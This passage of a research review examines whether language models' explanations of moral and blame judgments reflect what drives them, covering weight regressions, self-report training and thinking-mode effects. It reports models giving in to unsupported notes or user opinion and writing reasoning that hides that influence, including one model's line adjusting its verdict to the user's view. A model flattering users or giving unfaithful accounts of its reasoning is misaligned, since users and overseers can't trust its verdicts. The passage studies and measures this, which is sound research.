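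GPT-4o's score of 48.6% here is suspiciously low, because it scored 94% on the commonsense questions of a Japanese ethics dataset in *JETHICS* (2025). *DecodingTrust* (2023) also found that GPT-4 came within 1.1% of the best specially trained model on the commonsense part of the benchmark that Kim and Flanigan used. Their study also included questions about duties, justice and virtues, which may be harder, but rewriting every question as a choice between two options may have contributed to the low score. The finding that models often change moral answers because of an unsupported note doesn't depend on the official answers being right.

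Asking the models to reason in one or two sentences before answering raised the moral rates to 50.7% and 51.0%. For GPT-4o, the rate of abandoning correct answers rose from 13.1% to 34.1%. The researchers don't report how often reasoning changed an answer when there was no note, so pressure may not account for the whole increase. Telling models to ignore outside opinion reduced both rates by about 20 percentage points, so it blocked helpful notes about as much as misleading ones.

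Deferring to a note can be legitimate, because real agreement among experts is evidence, especially for someone who is unsure. These notes, however, named no experts and offered no way to check them. When a model does defer, its reasoning should make that clear, but it rarely did. Kim and Flanigan used GPT-4o-mini to classify 250 reasoning texts in which models had given in to a misleading note on a moral question. It classified only 0.8% as relying on the note as their sole reason. In 16%, the reasoning reached the right answer but the model gave the wrong one. In 81.6%, the note had influenced the argument itself.

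In an example of the last kind, a note said that most people had chosen the option that called an action acceptable. The model wrote that staying up late to help one's boss is "commonly accepted in professional settings", and so is morally acceptable. It presented this as a fact about working life and did not mention the note. Readers can't easily tell from such a text whether the reason came from the note or the model would have given it anyway, and GPT-4o-mini had the same difficulty when it classified the texts. Comparing how often the argument appears with and without the note would answer this better than reading the reasoning alone.

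## Whether models can report how much weight each factor carries

A model that leaves a factor out of its reasons might still name it if asked directly how much each factor counted. Researchers can check the answer by estimating the weights from the model's choices. So far they have mostly done this for choices between things like medicines, policies and apartments, not for judgments of blame.

### Estimating weights from choices

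Suppose a model reads about two nurses who each gave an overdose, and chooses which one is more to blame. The stories differ in how clear each nurse's duty to check was, how good an opportunity she had to notice the error, and how badly the patient was harmed. The experimenter codes each factor as −1 (low), 0 (medium) or 1 (high), and writes d for nurse A's level minus nurse B's. Logistic regression relates these differences to p, the probability that the model chooses A:

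ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁ × d(duty) + b₂ × d(opportunity) + b₃ × d(harm)

The number b₀ measures any general preference the model has for answering "A", and the other three numbers are the weights. A computer finds the values that make the model's actual choices over hundreds of pairs most probable. The table applies invented weights to one pair, with b₀ set to zero.

| Factor | Weight | Nurse A | Nurse B | Difference | Contribution |
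|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.4 | High | Low | 2 | 0.8 |
| Opportunity | 1.2 | Medium | High | −1 | −1.2 |
| Harm | 0.9 | High | Medium | 1 | 0.9 |

The contributions add up to 0.5, so the model should choose nurse A about 62% of the time. When it does, harm is the main factor. Opportunity has the largest weight overall, but here it counts towards blaming B. If the model named duty as its main reason, its answer would be wrong under a strict comparison, although duty contributed almost as much as harm.

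### Naming the factor that mattered most

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) used this method on choices between two drugs, two policies or two software options. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and was better than the other option on at least one. The model had to pick the option with the best five-year outcome and name the single most important attribute. They fitted a separate regression for every combination of model, setting and topic, using 4,800 answers to 400 problems, and tested it on 1,200 answers to 100 new problems.

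The table averages their results over the three topics. A match means the attribute the model named was also the main factor in the regression.

| Model | Choices predicted, thinking off | Choices predicted, thinking on | Main factor matched, thinking off | Main factor matched, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.6% | 80.2% | 47.8% | 63.5% |
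| Qwen3 14B | 83.4% | 81.5% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 77.1% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 43.6% |

The regression predicted 80.4% of choices, and the attribute the language model named matched the regression's main factor 61.0% of the time. This match rate is hard to interpret without knowing the highest and lowest rates to expect. When the regression predicts the wrong option, its main factor is an advantage of the option the model rejected. A model that names an advantage of the option it chose can't match that factor, so even perfect reports would match only about 80% of the time.

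Some matches are also automatic. If the attribute levels were drawn evenly and independently, each option was better on exactly one attribute in 24% of the problems. In those problems, a model that named its chosen option's only advantage would match whenever the regression predicted the choice. Under the same assumption, a model that named one of its chosen option's advantages at random would match roughly 50% to 60% of the time across all problems. The 61.0% average is therefore weak evidence that models know which attribute mattered most.

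Individual models differ a lot, however. GPT-5 mini with thinking on matched 85.2% of the time on policies, far more often than if it had named attributes at random. GPT-5 nano with thinking off matched only 36.8% of the time on software, so it must often have named a less influential attribute when a more influential one also favoured its choice. Thinking improved the match for three of the four model families on every topic. It reduced the match for Ministral, but Ministral's thinking version was a separately trained model whose choices were also harder to predict.

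Freedman and Toni also asked each model, in a new conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1. The top-scoring attribute matched the regression 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the attribute models named when making a choice. Models were therefore no better at explaining a choice they had just made. This resembles the finding that outsiders could guess the influences on people's judgments as well as the people themselves, except that here the outsider was another copy of the same model.

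Many of the mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally, like duty and harm in the example. In the quarter of cases where the two leading attributes were closest, models named a different attribute from the estimated main one 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the clearest leader. These figures use the main attribute behind the option the model chose, so wrong predictions don't inflate them.

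The models also rarely named an attribute that sounded irrelevant. When the experimenters replaced a drug's durability with the thickness of its label's border, the models named the border in 0.2% of answers, and it was the estimated main factor in 1.1%. The border really was irrelevant, whereas the harder case for explanations of blame is a factor like gender, which sounds irrelevant but changes the verdict.

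### Removing the stated and the estimated factor

When a model's answer differs from the regression's result, the regression could be wrong. To check, Freedman and Toni changed each attribute in turn in 314 cases where the two differed on the attribute. The cases came from GPT-5 mini on the topic of drugs, Qwen3 14B on policies and Ministral 3 14B on software, all with thinking off.

| Change to the problem | Choice changed when applied to the estimated main factor | Choice changed when applied to the stated main factor |
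|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute from both options | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set it to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

This is good evidence that the estimated factor usually had the larger effect when the two differed. Both kinds of edit gave the same result, and the regression weights were fitted on other problems.

The stated factor may still have had an effect, since removing it changed more than a third of the choices. But some choices would have changed anyway. Across the whole study, two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time when the order of the options or attributes could vary. The edits kept the order fixed, so chance changes were probably less common in the 314 cases, but the study didn't measure their rate there by asking the unedited questions again.

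The estimated factor isn't necessarily the true cause either, because removing it left about 40% of the choices unchanged. In some of these, the chosen option's other advantages were probably enough to decide it. Freedman and Toni describe their regression as a reconstruction of the decision, not direct access to it. They also selected the 314 cases for disagreement, so the percentages don't describe the models' explanations in general.

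A similar gap appeared when two models chose a cybersecurity plan for a hospital based on six attributes. The regression predicted 84.7% of GPT-5 mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen3 14B's, while the stated attribute matched in 64.4% and 56.0% of cases, respectively.

### Weights that common sense can't supply

A model that correctly reports giving the most weight to a drug's safety may only be repeating what people usually care about. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

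They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training data. A regression on the models' later choices recovered weights that correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences.

In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. These conversations didn't include their earlier choices, so the models couldn't work out the weights from them. In a second stage, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and the weights estimated from choices.

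| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, reported by the original model, which never learned them | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| New weights, after learning them from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| New weights, after training in self-report as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

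The first two rows are the most important. The original models' reports were nearly unrelated to the new weights, so the trained models must have learned something about their own preferences by practising the choices. After training in self-report, their accuracy approached about 0.80, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people.

The last two rows cover 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never learned, such as Jean Valjean, who is choosing a cereal. These results suggest that training in self-report also helps models report their existing preferences. But common sense could again explain the results, because most people could guess what Jean Valjean would want from a cereal. A better test would compare a model's reports about itself with another model's guesses about it.

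These correlations and Freedman and Toni's 61.0% measure different things. A model can rank five attributes fairly well but misidentify the top one, or get only the top one right.

A model could report newly learned weights accurately without observing its decisions as it makes them. Plunkett and colleagues say that learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say the experiment has strong controls against guessing from the question, but raise the same possibility. They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent facts about its own internal states, and that accurate reports alone can't establish that it does.

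Suppose a model has learned that it generally gives intention the most weight when assigning blame. If it cited intention to explain every verdict, it would be right about most of them but wrong about any that the victim's gender had changed, which is where an accurate explanation matters most.

### Learning to choose before learning to report

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open Qwen3 models and followed them through training. Partway through, the largest model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model's reports became accurate without any training in reporting, but long after its choices did.

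The smaller models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, learned the choices about as well as the largest model, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with those choices. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain this. They also selected the largest model's training settings partly for accurate reports, so its success somewhat overstates its ability to report. A model's skill at applying a set of weights is therefore poor evidence that it can report them.

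Atkinson and colleagues also note that a report can be accurate even if the decision process didn't produce it. They compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurate their reports were. The parts of the network that contributed to choices and to reports overlapped more in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The two groups' similarity scores overlapped too much to classify a single model reliably, but the difference in averages suggests that some accurate reports share a cause with the choices they describe.

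### When people grade the stated weights

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question of blame because it uses moral vignettes. Six models listed the morally relevant features of each story and gave them weights adding up to 100. They also explained why the features mattered, reached a judgment and said what else they would want to know. Members of the public answered the same questions. Nearly 600 assessors in each of two experiments then compared pairs of responses and chose the better one on each point.

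The first experiment used 12 published vignettes, and assessors preferred the weights from three of the models to those from the public. The second used 12 new stories that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, and assessors thought two models weighted the features worse than the public did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than the public in the first experiment and worse in the second, with its estimated chance of beating a human response on weighting falling from about 54% to 42%. The human responses were a demanding comparison because Kilov and colleagues had picked the best of several for each story.

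The assessors judged whether the weights looked right, which is a test of plausibility. Kilov and colleagues never altered a feature to see whether the judgment changed, so they did not test how the features affected it. A model could give a nurse's obligation 40 points out of 100, convince the assessors that the weight was right, and still reach the same verdict if the obligation were removed.

Their design could easily include such a test. For each feature that a model listed, an experimenter could change the feature, ask for a new judgment and compare how much the judgment changed with the weight the model reported. The second set of stories would be especially useful, because a model might leave an irrelevant detail out of its list and still be influenced by it.

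### Training explanations to predict behaviour

If a mismatch between explanations and behaviour is measurable, developers can also train models to reduce it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose to do this by training models for self-consistency. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't detect a contradiction between two answers that each look reasonable. Pres and colleagues would score related answers together and add the result to the usual training goal:

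usual goal + λ × average consistency score

The consistency score is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't, and λ sets how much consistency counts. The proposed test for explanations would be to take the factors described as decisive in a model's chain of thought, write a new case in which those factors differ, and check whether the model's answer changes as its reasoning implied. If a model blamed the nurse mainly because checking was her job, the new case would make checking a colleague's job. If the model's blame rating for the nurse stayed the same, the score would be −1.

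A model could improve its score either by no longer citing obligation or by giving obligation real weight in its verdicts. Pres and colleagues call the first change self-description and the second self-alignment. If gender biases a model's verdicts but the model says gender is irrelevant, it could become consistent by admitting the bias or by losing it, and losing it is clearly better morally.

This method, like others that change only the factors an explanation cites, would miss a hidden gender bias unless someone added cases that vary uncited factors. Pres and colleagues warn that a model might learn bland, overcautious answers that never contradict each other, and that consistency could make it worse at tasks that need flexibility. They suggest combining the method with training for helpful and specific answers. They describe the chain-of-thought version as a way to train models but report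 no experiment on it.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) ran a related experiment. They gave a model a question with a hint added, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. A second model read the first model's reasoning and predicted what its answer would have been without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence correctly. Hase and Potts then trained the first model towards reasoning that allowed correct predictions and away from reasoning that didn't.

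They scored the predictions with

√( share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared )

A model would score zero if it always said the hint had influenced its answer, or if it never did. Training raised the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions, two of them about ethics. On a sentence-comparison task, the second model detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. The low false-alarm rate means the model hadn't simply learned to mention every hint.

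One question came from a forum post by a woman who ate the last donut after her husband had said he was saving it for the morning. When the user added that they thought this was acceptable, the model changed its answer to "acceptable". Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning but justified its answer by saying that the act was trivial. After training, it reasoned that people would typically condemn the act, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

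The second explanation is much more faithful, but the verdict is no better, because Hase and Potts trained the model to report what influenced it and did not train it to resist that influence. Such a report is still useful, because a reader can discount the verdict.

The method worked far less well for other changes. When the new questions were more varied, for example by asking about different things or reversing the question, the second model's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On everyday moral questions, even that gain came from answers that were easier to predict without the reasoning. For hints against an answer, the score rose only from 53% to 57% in a test on Qwen3 235B. Training on one of the two main kinds of change, added hints or varied questions, didn't transfer to the other.

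As with the training by Cheah and colleagues, developers would probably have to include changes of gender in the training before explanations revealed gender's influence on blame. They would need to know only how the model answered both versions of a story, whereas the self-report training by Plunkett and colleagues required knowing how much weight the model gave each factor.

### The missing test on blame

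No published study appears to have varied cause, intention and obligation, measured their effects on a model's blame verdicts, and compared these effects with the weights the model reports. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* counted the factors cited in explanations.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) did the closest work on this question in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They adapted real forum posts and wrote vignettes that vary whether an agent acted intentionally, acted freely, foresaw the harm, could have prevented it and had a duty to prevent it. They asked 32 models separate questions about responsibility and blame, each with four possible answers from "no" to "high".

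In one vignette, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader and a soldier both know, but the platoon leader orders a strike on that building anyway, injuring the workers. Yu and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with experts' labels and examined the models' internal states, but didn't compare the models' stated reasons with what drove the verdicts.

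A direct test could start from such a story. The experimenter would vary whether the platoon leader was the only cause of the strike or one of two, whether he meant to hurt the workers, whether clearing the building was his job, and the workers' gender. The model would rate his blame from 0 to 10 in many separate conversations. With each factor coded as 0 or 1, a regression could estimate the effects:

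blame = b₀ + b₁ × cause + b₂ × intention + b₃ × obligation + b₄ × gender + b₅ × intention × obligation

The last term lets obligation affect blame for accidents but not for intentional harm, as the Path Model of Blame predicts. With the ratings from the earlier nurse example, b₃ would be 0.8 and b₅ would be −0.8. The experimenter should therefore ask the model about the two kinds of harm separately.

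Intention also needs a careful definition. Yu and colleagues define it as whether the agent meant to perform the action, not whether they wanted the result. By that definition, the platoon leader acted intentionally even if he hoped the workers would escape. An experimenter who used this definition would not be testing whether the agent harmed someone on purpose.

In new conversations, the model would explain its verdict and then estimate how many points each fact had added or removed. Points are better than shares of 100 because they use the same scale as the ratings. If a model attributed 3 points to intention and none to gender, researchers could check both estimates against the regression. Ratings also let the model blame two agents equally instead of forcing it to choose between them. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 study of how question formats affect the difference between models' stated and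 revealed preferences, avoids forced choices in moral dilemmas by letting models answer "equal" or "depends".

People and other models should also read the stories and guess each factor's effect on the verdict, to check whether the model's reports are more accurate than an outsider's guesses.

The method of Plunkett and colleagues would be a stricter test. An experimenter could train a model on the verdicts of invented judges with unusual standards, such as one who cares a lot about obligation and very little about intention. If the model could then report those standards without reading a description of them, its accuracy couldn't come from knowing how people usually assign blame.

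Finally, the experimenter would collect stories in which the stated main factor differed from the estimated one, change each of the two factors in turn, and ask the unchanged question again as a baseline. Close cases would be the most useful, because a small influence can change the verdict there. The vignettes by Yu and colleagues are publicly available and randomise names and genders, but some close cases would need to be added, because Yu and colleagues kept only questions on which both experts had given the same answer.

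## How reasoning before answering changes blame ratings

If reasoning before answering helps a model weigh facts as people do, its blame ratings should be closer to people's with thinking mode on than with it off. Testing this requires people to rate the same vignettes as the model, which must rate them both ways.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (August 2026) includes answers from people, from models with thinking on, and from models with thinking off, but it measures responsibility and fault rather than blame. Other studies either cover blame but use a narrow human standard, or switch thinking on and off without collecting human answers.

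### Responsibility for an illness

In the kidney stories from *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Patients A and B both need a transplant, but only one can have it. They are alike except that B drinks heavily, takes drugs, smokes or eats badly, which can lead to kidney failure. A gets the kidney because of B's habit. Respondents rated B's responsibility for the habit, the kidney failure and missing the transplant, each from 1 to 5.

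The human ratings came from an earlier experiment. The researchers gave the stories to 12 models and ran seven of these both with and without thinking, which made 19 configurations. They ran each configuration on the stories ten times, in separate conversations.

| B's responsibility for | People | Models without thinking | Models with thinking | Average change when the same model thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
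| The habit | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.41 | +0.11 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.66 | 3.91 | +0.36 |
| Missing the transplant | 3.56 | 3.23 | 3.55 | +0.56 |

Only the changes within the same model isolate the effect of thinking, because the group averages include four models that ran only without thinking and one that ran only with it. Both comparisons show effects in the same direction, however. Without thinking, models held B less responsible than people did for the kidney failure and for missing the transplant. With thinking, their averages came within 0.03 points of people's. Models agreed with people about the habit itself even without thinking, and the small change there could easily be chance.

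Thinking before answering raised blame ratings in five of the seven models, by an average of more than 0.7 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but hardly changed them in Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The evidence is strongest for missing the transplant, where the reported test statistic is possible only if ratings rose in all seven models.

People and models also responded similarly to a change in the facts. In half of the stories, B had given up the habit after the diagnosis. This lowered the models' ratings by 0.11 points for the habit, 0.46 for the kidney failure and 0.89 for missing the transplant. People's ratings fell by 0.08, 0.33 and 0.79. A faithful explanation of a model's rating for missing the transplant would therefore have to mention whether B had stopped.

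### Who should get the kidney

In every story in a second set, B had given up the habit, and B's doctor expected B to do as well as A after the transplant. Respondents chose who should get the kidney, or chose to decide randomly. They then rated how much they agreed with several statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

People gave the kidney to A 67.6% of the time and to B only 3.2% of the time. The models decided randomly 82.6% of the time. In the seven models tested with and without thinking, thinking raised the share of random choices from 81.5% to 88.0%, moving them slightly further from people. Most of this shift came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which chose A in 32.8% of trials without thinking and 1.7% with it, and GPT-5.4 mini, which went from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five rarely chose A in either mode, so their choices had little room to move further from people's.

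*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* concludes that reasoning widens the gap between holding a patient responsible and acting on that judgment. This is true on average, but for most of the models, reasoning raised the responsibility ratings and barely changed the choice.

The statement closest to blame was that, if A got the kidney because of B's habit, it was B's own fault for missing out. Models' agreement with this averaged 2.90 out of 7, compared with 4.84 for people. Their agreement that deciding by B's habit would be unfair was higher than people's (5.61, compared with 3.90). Thinking before answering tended to raise the models' fault ratings, but they remained well below people's with or without it.

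The researchers interpret the fault ratings as a sign that models treat B as responsible but avoid the moral criticism implied by "fault". The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the two sets of stories differ in other ways. When B had stopped, the models rated B's responsibility for missing the transplant at 2.92 out of 5, just below the midpoint. When B had stopped and had known the risk, they rated B's fault at 3.82 out of 7, also just below the midpoint. So in similar stories, the models rated B about equally low on responsibility and fault.

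The preference for chance is fairly robust. In five models, it was nearly as strong when the researchers renamed the option "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance", but it fell to 59.1% when they renamed it "decline to choose". The preference also depends partly on context. In the main experiment, a model saw all the stories in one conversation. When it saw each question alone, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%.

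The researchers argue that this preference doesn't come only from training models to avoid answers that look discriminatory, because the models also rate the alternative as unfair. But the same training could teach a model to call the alternative unfair.

### What the patient knew about the risk

The second set of stories also varied whether B had known that the habit could cause kidney failure. B's knowledge had a large effect on the models' ratings and very little on people's. The table averages the models' ratings over all 19 configurations.

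| Statement, rated from 1 to 7 | Models: B knew the risk | Models: B had no easy way to know | People: average | People: largest gap between conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B was responsible for the habit | 6.38 | 3.87 | 5.95 | 0.03 |
| B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.07 | 2.08 | 5.17 | 0.41 |
| B was at fault for missing the transplant | 3.82 | 1.45 | 4.84 | 0.61 |
| Deciding by the habit would be unfair | 5.30 | 6.21 | 3.90 | 0.14 |

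When B knew the risk, models held B about as responsible for the kidney failure as people did. Nearly all of the difference on that question comes from stories in which B knew less. Ratings of fault still differ when B knew the risk, but by a smaller amount.

In another version, B didn't know the risk but could easily have found out, and most people in B's community knew. Models treated this version much like one where B knew the risk. In three more versions, somebody had told B that the habit was safe, and models treated these much like one where B had no easy way to find out. It made little difference whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI system.

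These ratings fit the Path Model of Blame better than people's ratings do, because a patient who couldn't easily learn the risk was much less able to prevent the illness. People in the earlier experiment gave that patient nearly the same blame as one who had known the risk all along. Thinking could therefore make models agree with people here only by making them ignore a good excuse.

### Reasoning that mentions responsibility and sets it aside

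The researchers also examined what models wrote before choosing at random, collecting reasoning from five models in 450 new trials. Of these trials, 83% ended in a random choice. In 279 of these random-choice trials, the model had also rated B as highly responsible. A keyword search classified the reasoning in 97% of those 279 trials as acknowledging B's responsibility and then appealing to fairness or equal treatment as a reason to disregard it.

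The 97% is a rough figure because almost any argument for a random choice will contain a word like "fair" or "equal". The researchers call their keyword search coarse. OpenAI doesn't reveal its models' raw chains of thought, so for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini the researchers used explanations written for the reader instead.

The reasoning traces are good evidence that models didn't overlook B's responsibility. They are weaker evidence that an argument about fairness led to the choice. Models mostly chose at random even when they didn't reason first, so the reasoning may spell out a preference they already had.

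The reasoning may also be slightly inaccurate about that preference. Across all 19 configurations, models gave the kidney to A in 24.2% of trials when B had known the risk and in 7.5% when B had no easy way to know. A fact that makes B more responsible made some models more likely to favour A. If one of these models reasons that responsibility should play no part, its reasoning leaves out a factor that affects its choices. Finding out how often this happens would require comparing each model's reasoning with the shift in its own choices.

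### Verdicts and ethical labels in 100 scenarios

The kidney stories cover only one kind of case. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models with thinking on and off in 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, everyday wrongs such as cheating and disloyalty, and policy questions such as predictive policing. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict and then named the ethical framework behind it from six options, including utilitarian (judging acts by their outcomes) and deontological (judging them by duties and rules).

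The table compares each model's majority verdict and majority label over three answers in each mode. Reasoning length is in tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write.

| Model | Verdict changed | Framework changed | Average reasoning length with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 tokens |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 tokens |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 tokens |
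| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 tokens |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 tokens |

In every model, thinking changed the ethical framework used to label the verdict more often than it changed the verdict itself. If a model labels the same verdict utilitarian in one mode and deontological in the other, both labels could be fair, because many acts are wrong under either framework. But with thinking off, the model gives the label only after the verdict, so the label is a post-hoc explanation. Because the label changes so easily, it is a poor guide to what drove the verdict.

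Some of these changes are probably noise. Even within one mode, a model's three answers disagreed on the verdict in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and on the framework in 4 to 22. Taking the majority of three answers reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. A second set of answers with thinking off would have shown how many majorities change by chance. Frameworks also have more room to change than verdicts, because there are six framework labels and only two verdicts.

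The thinking conditions differed widely across the five models. Claude wrote 33 tokens of reasoning, about a sentence or two, while Qwen3.5 wrote about 80 times as much. Claude's stable verdicts are therefore weak evidence of how longer reasoning would affect its ratings. Gemini's lowest setting doesn't turn thinking off completely, so its comparison was between minimal and low thinking. Differences in reasoning length don't fully explain how many verdicts changed, since GPT-5.5 wrote much less than Gemini and changed more verdicts.

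With thinking off, the models gave conflicting verdicts on 21 of the 100 scenarios. On these 21, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with thinking on. Madur treats this result cautiously because it isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Also, scenarios picked because the models disagreed once will tend to show more agreement the next time, even if thinking has no effect. Agreement over all 100 scenarios hardly changed.

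Another test, relevant to hidden factors such as gender, used ten sets of three stories that differed only in details like a person's race, religion or occupation. With thinking on, the number of sets in which verdicts varied fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5. No model became less consistent. This is mildly encouraging, but a change in one or two sets out of ten could be chance.

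Madur tested moral judgment in general, and had no human answers to show whether the changes brought models closer to people. *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* (2025), a workshop study, compared models with people on taboo dilemmas, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI systems. It found that models that answered without reasoning were closer to human intuitions. Models that reasoned tended to choose by consequences or by rules, and sometimes overrode a person's autonomy or privacy. Because the dilemmas concern what is acceptable or what to do, the results are only indirect evidence about blame.

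### Anger and blame for negligence

The legal vignettes in *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026) are mostly about negligence, such as drunk driving or a lapse in workplace safety. In one, a used car salesman named Dave sells a car he knows has a hidden defect, and the customer later pays $1,000 to repair it. The model rated from 1 to 5 how strongly it agreed that Dave should be blamed and, separately, that his punishment should be severe.

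The effect of unrelated anger on these ratings depended on whether thinking was on. The experimenters induced the anger either by describing an angry state in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with anger to the model's internal state. Adding the pattern tended to raise both blame and recommended punishment when thinking was on, but when it was off, the effect was weaker in some models and vanished or reversed in others.

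Thinking therefore made the direction of the models' response to anger more like people's, though the evidence comes from a few open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Only the two Qwen3 models let the experimenters switch thinking on and off, so for Olmo 3 they compared two separately trained versions. They measured how far anger moved the ratings, so their results don't show whether thinking brings a calm model's blame ratings closer to people's.

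In people, anger has less influence on blame when they expect to have to justify their answers. Writing out reasons did not seem to protect models in the same way, since anger had a more reliable effect on the models that reasoned. The researchers suggest that reasoning lets a model rationalise the induced emotion.

On other tasks in the same study, thinking made models less like people. When choosing between a gamble and a sure payment, Qwen3 4B with thinking on almost always took the option with the higher expected value. It also weighted losses barely more than equal gains, whereas people typically feel losses more strongly.

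### Four ways of asking for a blame judgment

Yu and colleagues compared the largest number of models on blame, using prompts instead of a thinking switch. For their October 2026 benchmark, they wrote 11 story templates about events such as a traffic accident, an allergic reaction and a military strike, and filled them in to make 472 stories. In some stories one person supervises or commands another, and in others nobody is in charge. They also took 864 conflicts from the forum Am I the Asshole? and had a language model rewrite them as short third-person accounts.

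There were 8,800 separate questions about responsibility and blame across English and Chinese. Two experts in social psychology independently answered all of them on the same four-level scale as the models. The experts agreed on 86.8% of the questions, and the benchmark keeps only those 7,639.

Each of the 32 models then answered under four prompts. The table averages results over all models and over responsibility and blame. The rank correlation measures how well a model ordered the people within a story from least to most responsible or blameworthy.

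| Prompt | What the model had to do | Same answer as the experts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Answer without giving any reasoning | 40.5% | 0.373 |
| Step by step | Analyse the story first | 43.1% | 0.397 |
| Self-review | Answer with a brief reason, then reconsider | 40.3% | 0.337 |
| Theory-guided | Analyse five named factors first | 41.9% | 0.387 |

Step-by-step reasoning brought models closest to the experts, but only by 2.7 percentage points over a direct answer. Averaged over all four prompts, models matched the experts on 43.1% of responsibility questions, only slightly more than the 41% or so they would have matched by always giving the most common answer. The margin was larger for blame, at 39.8% compared with about 31%.

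Self-review didn't help, and it worsened the ordering of people within a story. Under this prompt, the model answers before any real analysis, so its later reflection may only justify that answer, or may replace a good answer because the prompt implies that something is wrong. Distinguishing these possibilities would require counting how often the second answer differed from the first and which was right, which the averages don't show.

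The theory-guided prompt named the five factors that the vignettes vary, such as intention and obligation, but left the model to work out whether each was present. It helped less than an open request to reason, which is surprising because the experts' own instructions for blame questions mentioned many of the same factors. This may be because the prompt didn't specify when each factor matters. A model may, for instance, count obligation in intentional harm, where the Path Model gives it no role.

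Having the correct value of every factor isn't enough to reproduce the experts' answers either. Yu and colleagues also tried a simple formula that combined these values by fixed rules. It matched the experts on 46.9% of blame questions, which is better than the average language model, which had only the story. Much of the difficulty must lie in how the experts combined the factors, or in details that the five factors don't cover.

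The gain from reasoning also varies widely between models. The next table gives the share of blame questions on which each of five models matched the experts.

| Model | Direct | Step by step | Self-review | Theory-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 32% | 43% | 33% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 53% | 47% | 53% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51% | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| Grok 4.3 | 60% | 61% | 60% | 59% |
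| GPT-5 nano | 50% | 47% | 46% | 44% |

GLM-4 gained ten points from reasoning step by step, Grok 4.3 gained almost nothing, and GPT-5 nano did worse. GPT-5 nano's rank correlation for blame barely changed, from 0.53 with a direct answer to 0.54 with reasoning, so reasoning hardly affected how well it judged who was more to blame within a story. Reasoning mostly changed how severe a label the model gave each person.

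Comparisons with the direct prompt may also understate the effect of reasoning. That prompt told models not to write out any reasoning, but this doesn't switch off a thinking mode. DeepSeek-R1 and other models trained to reason before every answer may have reasoned under all four prompts.

Agreement with two experts is a narrow standard. The experts judged carefully from written definitions, and the benchmark leaves out every question on which they disagreed, so it probably favours clear cases. Yu and colleagues don't treat the experts' answers as the general public's view or as the only correct verdict.

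### Why the direction varies

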